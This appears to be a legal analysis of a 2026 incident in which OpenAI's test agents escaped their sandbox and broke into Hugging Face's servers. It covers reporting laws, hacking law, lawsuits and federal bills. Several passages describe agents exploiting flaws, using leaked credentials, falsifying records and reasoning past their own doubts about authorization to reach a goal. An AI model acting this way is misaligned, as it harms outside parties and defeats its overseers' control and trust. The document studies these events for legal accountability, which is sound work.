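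If the breach did qualify, the reporting deadline is also debatable. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July, and 15 days from then is 4 August. But if deception made the event reportable, OpenAI could argue that it discovered the incident only when it found the falsified records, on a date it has not published. That argument is harder to make in New York and Illinois, where the 72 hours can start once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

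A report would have revealed little. On California's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. The state may pass reports to the federal government, but none of the three laws requires the developer to tell the victim. Arnold and Llerena also object to the deception category. They argue that a report is supposed to start an investigation, but a developer often cannot know whether an event involved deception or increased catastrophic risk until somebody has investigated.

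### The 10^26 threshold

The preceding analysis assumes that the agents ran on frontier models. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power it used to train either GPT-5.6 Sol or the research prototype, so the lawyer has to ask. The figure may be lower than expected. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high.

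The state laws count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a figure for the original run alone would be weak evidence. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, points out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, could have used more.

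This matters because the laws apply the threshold twice. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above it. Most duties then apply only to the models that are themselves above it. For a smaller model from the same company, these duties lapse:

- including the model in the published safety framework;
- publishing a transparency report when releasing it;
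- sending the state summaries of catastrophic risk from its internal use;
- reporting a critical safety incident that involves it.

A company with no model above the threshold is not a frontier developer, however capable its models are. If OpenAI's research prototype used fewer than 10^26 operations, an incident involving only that prototype was not reportable under SB 53, even if it had killed someone. The state would then have had to base its case on the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

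A few provisions partly cover smaller models. California's whistleblower protection applies to danger from any "foundation model", the broader category of general-purpose models, if the employer is a frontier developer. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents could therefore warn the attorney general about a smaller model if the danger was on the catastrophic scale. The equivalent Illinois section uses a definition of catastrophic risk limited to frontier models. California and Illinois also encourage, but do not require, developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

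The rule on adding up computing power covers some derived models. If a developer takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold. The rule is less clear about a small model trained on a larger one's answers. The developer could argue that the larger model's training does not count because the developer did not modify that model.

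A company's own framework might promise more than the law requires. If it promises the same protections for every model above a certain level of cyber capability, the attorney general could argue that breaking the promise for a smaller model is a failure to comply with the framework. The company would answer that the law requires the framework to cover only frontier models and that the rest is voluntary. No reported decision has settled the question.

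Legislators knew the computing-power threshold would become outdated. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions so that they still cover models at the frontier. Only the legislature can adopt the recommendation. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, but its power to implement the act probably does not allow it to change the act's definitions. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power, those figures may be a poor measure of how many dangerous models the laws cover.

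### The California bills of September 2026

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen it. In an August post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed that developers monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This closely describes the Hugging Face breach and would not require proof of deception or catastrophic risk. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that smaller developers could not easily bear the cost of the extra staff and technology, so the proposal would protect OpenAI from competition.

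The four bills OpenAI endorsed on 9 September were a different package. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, they covered independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening against AI-enabled biological threats. Newsom signed the assessment and auditor bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that same week. The children's bill, SB 1119, and the biological screening bill were still awaiting his decision when OpenAI endorsed them, and neither has much to do with containment.

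According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) describes SB 813 as mandating independent risk assessments. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a framework for such assessments, which suggests that it governs how they are done without requiring developers to have them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of the bill that would set up a state commission to write the standards. Either way, the two new laws concern who may check a developer's work, and neither makes an agent's escape reportable.

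OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states build a national baseline that Congress can later codify (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The Trump administration has been trying to remove state rules instead.

### The federal challenge to state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, which the Justice Department set up in January 2026. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most onerous state laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override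 state ones.

The order did not and could not cancel any state law. Only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation authorized by such an act can displace state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to legislate. A developer that stopped complying with SB 53 because of the order would still be subject to enforcement by California's attorney general.

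The best-known court case so far concerned a different kind of law, Colorado's act on discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the act in April 2026. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act for the time being, and its legislature replaced it in May. The administration could fairly count that as a success, but the case produced no judgment that would bind other states.

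No court is known to have suspended any of the three frontier laws. SB 53 has been in force throughout 2026. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), checked in late October, still listed 1 January 2027 as the start date of New York's act. The state has since opened registration for large developers.

These laws would be difficult to challenge. No federal statute or regulation governs the containment of frontier agents, so the argument that federal law already occupies the field is weak. The administration could argue instead that one state is regulating commerce in the other 49, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states and rejected the idea that a law is invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. MultiState suggests that New York's narrower geographic scope may help it resist such a claim.

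A free speech challenge is probably the more serious threat. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that having to publish a framework likewise forces it to express opinions on a disputed subject. California would reply that the framework describes the company's own practices. The duty to report incidents looks safer because it requires a short factual account, sent confidentially to an agency.

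SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. All three state laws let the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, which a developer may then choose to follow instead. A developer that declares this choice violates the state act if it fails to meet the federal standard. California could therefore, in principle, make voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that opt in, if the guidance were strict enough. Illinois would also require the federal standard to include independent audits.

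### The EU's serious-incident duty

The European Union's AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, so the act covers many models that they miss. A serious incident includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, three weeks after the agents attacked Hugging Face. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,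 whichever is higher.

A US test of an unreleased model probably falls outside the duty. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which fits OpenAI's research prototype. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and ExploitGym was not one. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to exclude because it was already public. If OpenAI offered it in the EU, the company had to consider whether the model's part in the breach caused serious harm to property or infringed the data protection rights of Hugging Face's European users.

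OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, which gives signatories five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission takes the code into account when it judges compliance. Any report would go to the EU, but it could also be useful to the US government. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries' authorities if they have a confidentiality agreement with them.

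## Testing an agent's break-in against hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows prosecutors to bring charges for a break-in and victims to sue for damages. An OpenAI employee who did to Hugging Face what the company's agents did in July 2026 would very likely be guilty of at least one offence under the Act. The agents' conduct fits nearly every element, but the mental state is difficult to establish. The Act mainly punishes people who mean to enter a computer they have no right to enter, and no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

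Law firms quoted by the Independent Tribune said no court had considered how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion. Lawyers therefore have to argue from cases about a computer worm, a car's software and a police database.

### The offences

Four offences in the Act are most likely to apply to an agent's break-in. The table follows the statutory text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*.

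| Offence | What the defendant must do | Fault required for the damage | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization, or exceed authorized access, and obtain information | No damage needed | One year; five if, for example, the information is worth over $5,000 or the motive was commercial |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Intent | Ten years if the offence causes a listed harm; otherwise one |
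| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | Recklessness | Five years if the offence causes a listed harm; otherwise one |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | None, but there must be both damage and loss | One year |

The listed harms include causing, within one year, losses of at least $5,000 or damage to ten or more computers. A court can fine a company up to $500,000 for a felony, or twice the loss if that is more. Prosecutors can also charge individual employees.

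Three of the four offences require intentional access. The fourth, (a)(5)(A), requires intentional damage, which would be at least as hard to prove against OpenAI. OpenAI's staff knew that the agents would send commands, but nothing published suggests that anyone wanted to harm Hugging Face's machines.

In a case like this one, all four offences concern a "protected computer". The term covers any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication". That plainly includes the servers of a platform with customers across the country. It can also include computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communication, so an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal is not automatically outside the Act. A further offence, (a)(3), protects the nonpublic computers of federal agencies even when the intruder takes nothing. It could apply to computers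 at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it too requires intentional access.

### Who accessed Hugging Face's computers?

Accessing a computer means entering the system or a part of it, such as a file or database. The agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers, so access clearly occurred. The leading case on who counts as accessing a computer when an agent enters it is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided it on 4 August 2026, three weeks after the breach.

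Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. When a user asked for a product on Amazon, the assistant took screenshots of the browser, sent them to Perplexity's servers and received instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and sued in November 2025. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against Perplexity, in March 2026, but the appeals court vacated it.

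The judges began with the word "whoever", which means a person or a company, so the assistant could not itself access anything in the legal sense, however advanced it was. The court concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, which resolves real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It was concerned that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution as accomplices.

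The decision protects some makers of agents, but it offers OpenAI little protection for the July break-in, because OpenAI was also the user and no customer had given the agents a task. If a tool's entry counts as its user's entry, this one could only be OpenAI's.

OpenAI also does badly on the two questions that the law firm Wilson Sonsini draws from the case: who controls what the tool does, and how directly the company's servers communicate with the target. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* also warns that a developer could be liable if its agent is more autonomous or in more direct contact with the target's servers. The July agents ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of the attack went through the sandbox they had taken over at Modal, but that does not put OpenAI in Perplexity's position, because Perplexity reached Amazon through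 a shopper who had requested the purchase, whereas Modal's customer had not asked the agents to do anything.

OpenAI could still argue that it did not direct the agents to Hugging Face. Comet's users told the assistant to go to Amazon, whereas OpenAI's staff told each agent to exploit a particular program and warned it against other routes. It is unclear whether a person "accesses" a computer when a tool reaches it against instructions. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a developer could control an agent in a way that lets the developer gain entry through it, and expressly did not decide whether an agent's maker could be liable in tort.

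The decision may not be final. It concerned only Amazon's chances of winning, and Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's argument that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems. A lawyer relying on the decision would need to check the outcome of that petition.

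### Without authorization

The Supreme Court's main decision on authorization is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database for his work, and the Court reversed his conviction. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or folders, but not when they look at permitted information for a bad reason.

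*Van Buren* helps employees and customers who misuse access they already have, but not intruders who never had access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents exploited two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, one to extract credentials from its servers and the other to run commands on them. Those servers were closed to outsiders, and Hugging Face had not given anyone at OpenAI permission to enter.

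The agents had earlier found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset. Reading a public page is probably lawful, since the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". Using the credentials is different, because neither the users nor Hugging Face had agreed to it, and finding a password in public does not give someone permission to use it. Anthropic's visa applications are the furthest from unauthorized access, because the agent submitted forms on a website open to anyone.

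### Did anyone intend the access?

The original version of (a)(2) said "knowingly". Congress changed this to "intentionally" in 1986. The Senate committee explained that the access had to be the person's "conscious objective", so that the offence would not cover mistaken, inadvertent or careless intrusions. A developer that loses control of an agent through carelessness seems to fall within that exclusion.

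The agents' own reasoning does not appear to fill the gap. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that an AI system can carry out the prohibited act of entering a computer but cannot have the guilty mind that the crime requires, because in law it is property. If employees had written the reasoning that OpenAI published, a prosecutor would show it to a jury. One agent observed that using a leaked credential against an outside company was arguably unauthorised, then cited its goal as a reason to go on. Another held back until a different agent told it to proceed and set a six-minute deadline.

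A prosecutor also can't easily attribute the agents' reasoning to the company. Courts hold a corporation criminally liable by treating what an employee did and intended at work as the corporation's own, but an AI agent is not an employee. The law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate that OpenAI's reports would read like an indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent", but current law does not treat the two as equivalent.

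Federal law punishes a person who uses an innocent intermediary to commit a crime, such as someone who tricks a courier into carrying drugs. But that rule applies to those who "willfully" cause the prohibited act, so liability under it also depends on what OpenAI's staff intended.

Mukherjee and Chang describe how prosecutors treated a similar gap. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. They later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang warn that the nearest human can be blamed regardless of how much control that person had. OpenAI's on-call staff, who let a test run continue on 27 June, might reasonably worry about that. However, the CFAA offences require intention, whereas the driver's offence did not require an intention to hurt anyone.

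### The Morris worm

The security writer Bruce Schneier has asked why OpenAI does not face charges under the CFAA, and how the breach differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the early internet to show how weak the network's security was. He tried to limit how often it would reinfect a machine but misjudged the rate, and it crashed computers at universities and military sites across the country. A jury convicted him, and the federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991).

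Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage. The court held that the law at the time required prosecutors to prove only that he intended the access. He had accounts at Cornell and a few other universities, but he designed the worm to exploit software flaws and guess passwords to get into computers where he had no account.

Morris meant his program to enter strangers' computers, though he didn't expect the harm it caused. OpenAI wanted its agents to break into test programs inside a sandbox, and nothing published suggests that it meant them to enter Hugging Face's servers. A prosecutor can cite *Morris* to show that a program's author remains responsible when it spreads further than the author expected, but only if the author meant it to enter other people's machines.

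Congress has since divided the old offence into the three parts of (a)(5). The rule applied to Morris survives most clearly in (a)(5)(C), which covers intentional access that causes damage and loss, even if the intruder could not have foreseen them.

### The recklessness theory

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, proposed in *AI Gone Rogue* to get around the problem of intent by using the recklessness standard already in (a)(5)(B). They argued that OpenAI had given a highly capable model a hacking task, deliberately disabled its safeguards and left it a restricted route to the internet. A prosecutor or plaintiff could call that reckless disregard of a known risk.

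This theory plausibly describes OpenAI's conduct. Recklessness generally means being aware of a serious risk and taking it anyway, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents escape in May and June. The theory is weaker against Anthropic. Anthropic says that a misconfiguration left its test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no connection. The company could hardly have consciously disregarded the risk if it didn't know the connection existed.

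But under (a)(5)(B) a person must intentionally access a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly cause damage. The Ninth Circuit's *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction, lists the intentional access and the reckless damage as separate elements, and the prosecution must prove each beyond a reasonable doubt. OpenAI was arguably careless about whether a break-in would happen, but the Act has no offence of reckless access.

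The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite don't close this gap. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a car owner's claim proceed after a remote software update caused unintended damage. Porsche had sent the update deliberately, so the access was intentional, as in *Morris*.

A prosecutor could try to argue that OpenAI, by intentionally running a hacking agent, intentionally accessed everything the agent then entered. The rule of lenity and the Senate committee's 1986 explanation would both weigh against that reading of the statute.

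Cohen and colleagues also advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment and who approved it, because this record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. The advice is sound only for a company that acts on what it records. A memo that identifies the chance of an escape and accepts it for weak reasons can be used against the company, as good evidence that it knew of the risk.

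### Does a second incident make the next one knowing?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company whose agents hacked an outsider could say it did not know that they might. After a second, third or fourth incident, he says, "we can’t say that anymore" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). He acknowledges that applying the CFAA would be complicated.

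Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) makes the same point more cautiously. The law firm distinguishes between a user who orders a hack, a user whose vague instructions predictably lead to one, and an agent that does something neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated. It considers intent very hard to prove in the last case, assuming nothing similar has happened before. Ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change that conclusion, and OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters after at least some staff had seen warnings.

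Alston & Bird also raise wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing what they took care not to find out. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) that the defendant must believe something is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI investigated after its package service crashed on 4 July, repaired the flaws it had found and told the vendor, which is roughly the opposite of deliberate avoidance. Its investigation may have been poor, but the Court said that negligence and even recklessness do not amount to wilful blindness.

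Kajunju's argument has two weaknesses in a CFAA case. First, knowing that agents sometimes hack outsiders is different from knowing that a particular test will end that way, though the difference shrinks as the risk rises. Second, most of the relevant offences require intentional access, and Congress deliberately replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in (a)(2). However, courts often treat a result that a person knows to be practically certain as intended, and an escape would be close to certain if a developer reran the same agents on the same tasks in the same unrepaired sandbox.

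Better monitoring may eventually make these cases easier to prosecute. OpenAI says it is investing heavily in systems that monitor its agents' written reasoning so that it can intervene sooner. If such a system alerted an engineer that an agent was inside another company's server, and the engineer let the run continue to see what happened, a human would have known about the access and chosen to prolong it. That would be much closer to an ordinary hacking case than anything known about the events in July.

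### Would the Justice Department bring charges?

The Justice Department's charging policy for the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* makes a case over the July breach unlikely. Under the policy, last updated in May 2022, prosecutors will not charge access "without authorization" unless they are ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made it unauthorised. OpenAI first linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. Unless internal messages show that somebody knew earlier, prosecutors could not meet that standard.

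Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He also doubted that rewriting the Act for AI would help, because such laws are meant to be neutral about technology. Bailey helped shape the department's CFAA policies, so his view probably reflects how its specialists would approach the case.

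Other parts of the policy favour a prosecution. Prosecutors should consider how sensitive the affected system was and whether deterrence matters more because the crime is new or the technique sophisticated. But these factors only help prosecutors decide whether to bring a case they can already prove.

Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline cases about good-faith security research, which could include a benchmark of hacking ability. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and in a way designed to avoid harm. ExploitGym might qualify, but the entry into Hugging Face would not, because its purpose was to obtain or fake a test result. OpenAI could answer that it intended only the test. The policy gives defendants no rights in court, and the department can change it.

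Executive Order 14409's instruction to prioritise AI hacking cases may not apply to the July breach. As quoted by Cohen and colleagues, it covers anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization" and specifically mentions people "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully. "Utilizes" and "employing" suggest someone using AI to commit a crime, and it would be a stretch to say that OpenAI employed its agents to attack Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues write that companies may now face legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier, but Alston & Bird note that the order does not expand the Act.

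As of early December 2026, no federal prosecutor is publicly known to have charged anyone over the 2026 agent incidents. OpenAI has said it communicated with law enforcement about the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The most visible official investigation is at the state level. Axios reported in late August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident and that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents could show who approved restarting the tests and what they knew.

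### Damage, loss and the victim's federal claim

The CFAA defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. The definition leaves out confidentiality, so most of the agents' copying of private data from Hugging Face probably does not count as damage. Their change to a private code repository does count, and their full control of at least one machine arguably does. The agents ran code on 41 production servers, so prosecutors could also try to show damage to ten or more computers, but they would need evidence that the agents impaired at least ten of them.

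Loss is easier to establish. It includes any reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system. Hugging Face's clean-up costs must be far above $5,000.

Subsection (g) lets a victim sue for compensation and an injunction. The case must involve one of five factors, most commonly a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. A victim that relies only on that factor can recover economic losses, but not damages for harms such as distress. A victim must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, so Hugging Face has until about July 2028.

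A civil plaintiff has a lower burden of proof than a prosecutor but must prove the same offence, because subsection (g) allows suits only by those who suffer damage or loss "by reason of a violation". Hugging Face would therefore need to show that OpenAI intended the access or, under (a)(5)(A), the damage. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might sue under theories of recklessness or foreseeability, but subsection (g) does not relax the requirement of intent.

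Congress also barred suits under subsection (g) for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". OpenAI would argue that this covers a complaint about a badly trained model or an insecure sandbox. Hugging Face could reply that it was suing over how OpenAI ran a test. That reply has some force, but running a test negligently doesn't violate the CFAA either. The bar applies only to claims under subsection (g) and doesn't affect claims under state law.

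### California's hacking law and the autonomy defence

State law gives Hugging Face better prospects. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (Penal Code section 502) covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. Unlike the main federal offences, it requires only knowledge, which helps Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents, and it can apply to a company that did not enter the computer itself. The computer's owner can also sue without first proving a loss of $5,000.

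The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's claims under this law and the CFAA because the user, not Perplexity, had caused the access. That reasoning does not help OpenAI under either law, because OpenAI was itself the user. OpenAI would instead dispute that it acted knowingly. It knew that agents had escaped before, but it learned of the entry into Hugging Face only afterwards.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on this theory in San Francisco on 29 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly caused the access, took or used data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out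 of control without proper safeguards. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST also relies on California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Under this law, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI alleged to have harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI developed and used the agents, so it could not defend against a claim by Hugging Face simply by saying that the agents had acted on their own.

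AB 316 prevents a defendant from arguing that "the agents did it", but the plaintiff must still prove whatever the underlying law requires, including knowledge under section 502. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability. In practice, OpenAI would argue "we did not know" instead, relying on much the same evidence. AB 316 also has no effect on a federal prosecution.

Section 502 gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data. That would not be a problem for Hugging Face, but LASST owned none of what the agents attacked. AB 316 likewise refers to harm to "the plaintiff". An outside group usually gets around such limits by suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that violate some other law. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property to use it, but the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation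 can count staff time it diverted to respond to the practice. OpenAI will probably challenge whether LASST qualifies.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can issue injunctions and order the return of money, but it cannot award damages. LASST's suit therefore asks the court to prevent further hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If LASST won, a judge could impose containment duties on OpenAI that no legislature has enacted, and violating them would be contempt of court.

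A second suit under California's laws on unfair business practices seeks to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. A judge may well be reluctant to halt an industry based on predictions. The LASST case is narrower and rests on an event that OpenAI has admitted and described in detail.

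### Negligence and contract

A negligence claim does not require intent or knowledge. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused its losses. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence as a way to govern foundation model development. He reasons that negligence is the most general and flexible claim in the common law and that little regulation applies before harm occurs. His main concern is physical injury.

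The evidence that OpenAI was careless is fairly strong. Besides the warnings of May and June and the missing safeguards, OpenAI staff had helped document the behaviour. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* cites the ExploitGym paper of 11 May, which has sixteen authors, some of them from OpenAI. In that paper's tests, the earlier model GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the hidden answers, known as flags, but 90 did not count because the model had used a different vulnerability from the one assigned. OpenAI could fairly reply that choosing another flaw in a test is very different from attacking another company. Still, the paper showed that agents on this benchmark often ignored the limits of the task, and OpenAI then gave them a network they could get out of.

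Hugging Face would have more difficulty with its type of loss, because California courts generally do not allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial harm, meaning harm without injury to a person or property. Hugging Face would argue that the agents damaged its servers and code, or that its customer relationship with OpenAI created a duty. OpenAI would answer that the costs were mostly staff time and consultants' fees, and courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. The same rule would affect any company that spends heavily cleaning up after an agent that damaged nothing.

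OpenAI could also try to reduce its share of the damages by arguing that others were partly responsible, since California courts divide damages according to fault. Hugging Face's software had flaws, some of its users had left credentials in public, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in JFrog's product. But a jury might not be very sympathetic to a company that blames its victim for having security flaws, particularly ones nobody had found before.

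Axios describes a core dispute over whether companies should be strictly liable for what their agents do or liable only when they fail to take reasonable precautions. Courts already impose strict liability for a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, that remain highly risky however careful the operator is. OpenAI found that its public safeguards make such attacks much rarer. This suggests that precautions reduce the risk, which weakens the case for strict liability, but it also makes the failure to use those safeguards look more negligent.

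Hugging Face may have a simpler claim for breach of contract. OpenAI was its customer, and a platform's terms of service usually forbid unauthorised access. Such a claim generally doesn't require proof of fault, and the Ninth Circuit said in the Perplexity case that website owners can still regulate access through their terms. Ropes & Gray cite a dispute in which LinkedIn failed on appeal to stop a data-collection company under the CFAA, but later obtained a $500,000 judgment after a court found that the company had breached its user agreement. OpenAI would reply that its agents used other people's accounts, so its own agreement did not govern what they did. The terms may also cap damages.

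## Judging the bills that would require disclosure

Three published texts would create a federal duty to report AI incidents: the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), its *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and its *FRONTIER Act* (2026). None had become law by early December 2026. OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' escapes under any of them, but at different times and in very different amounts of detail. The differences come from a few choices that lawmakers have to make when writing any reporting rule.

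### The choices in a reporting rule

Legislators can decide which companies a bill covers based on computing power, revenue or what the companies' models can do. Computing power is easy to check, and a developer knows in advance whether it is covered, but computing power is an increasingly poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A revenue threshold exempts start-ups, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. A capability threshold is tied more directly to the danger, but somebody has to design the tests and keep them current.

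Legislators must also choose what triggers a report. A rule triggered by harm produces few reports and few disputes over whether one was due. But Arnold and Llerena point out that if only mass casualties or enormous losses count, the government will mostly learn what it would have known anyway. They would instead require reports of the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. They suggest unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. This would produce many more reports, so they would require little in each one and keep the narrow triggers for more burdensome disclosures.

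Aviation illustrates the case for including near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. But AI agents under test may probe their limits constantly, and a rule that counts every failed attempt could make the few that matter hard to find. The case for including internal deployment is simpler, because most of the July agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

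A short reporting deadline lets officials warn other possible targets while the agents are still active, but a longer one lets engineers stop the attack first and makes the report more accurate. If the deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, the developer has a reason not to look too closely. It is harder to postpone if it runs from when the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

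The recipient of a report should be able to act on it. Arnold and Llerena reason that a company bears most of the cost in generating the information, so it is wasteful to leave it with an office that has little authority. The recipient's ability to act also depends on what the report contains. A date and a short description are easy to supply, but they don't explain how an agent escaped or whether it could happen again.

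Companies will be more candid if their reports are confidential and nobody can use them against the company, but victims and prosecutors then get less from the reports. Investigative powers let an agency ask about what the company left out of its report. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the federal government set up in 2022 to examine major intrusions, could not compel anyone to give evidence and had no statute of its own. The Department of Homeland Security disbanded it in January 2025, during its inquiry into the hacking of American telecoms companies.

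Penalties have to be large enough to matter to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A single $1 million fine is probably too small, but one that accrues daily might be large enough.

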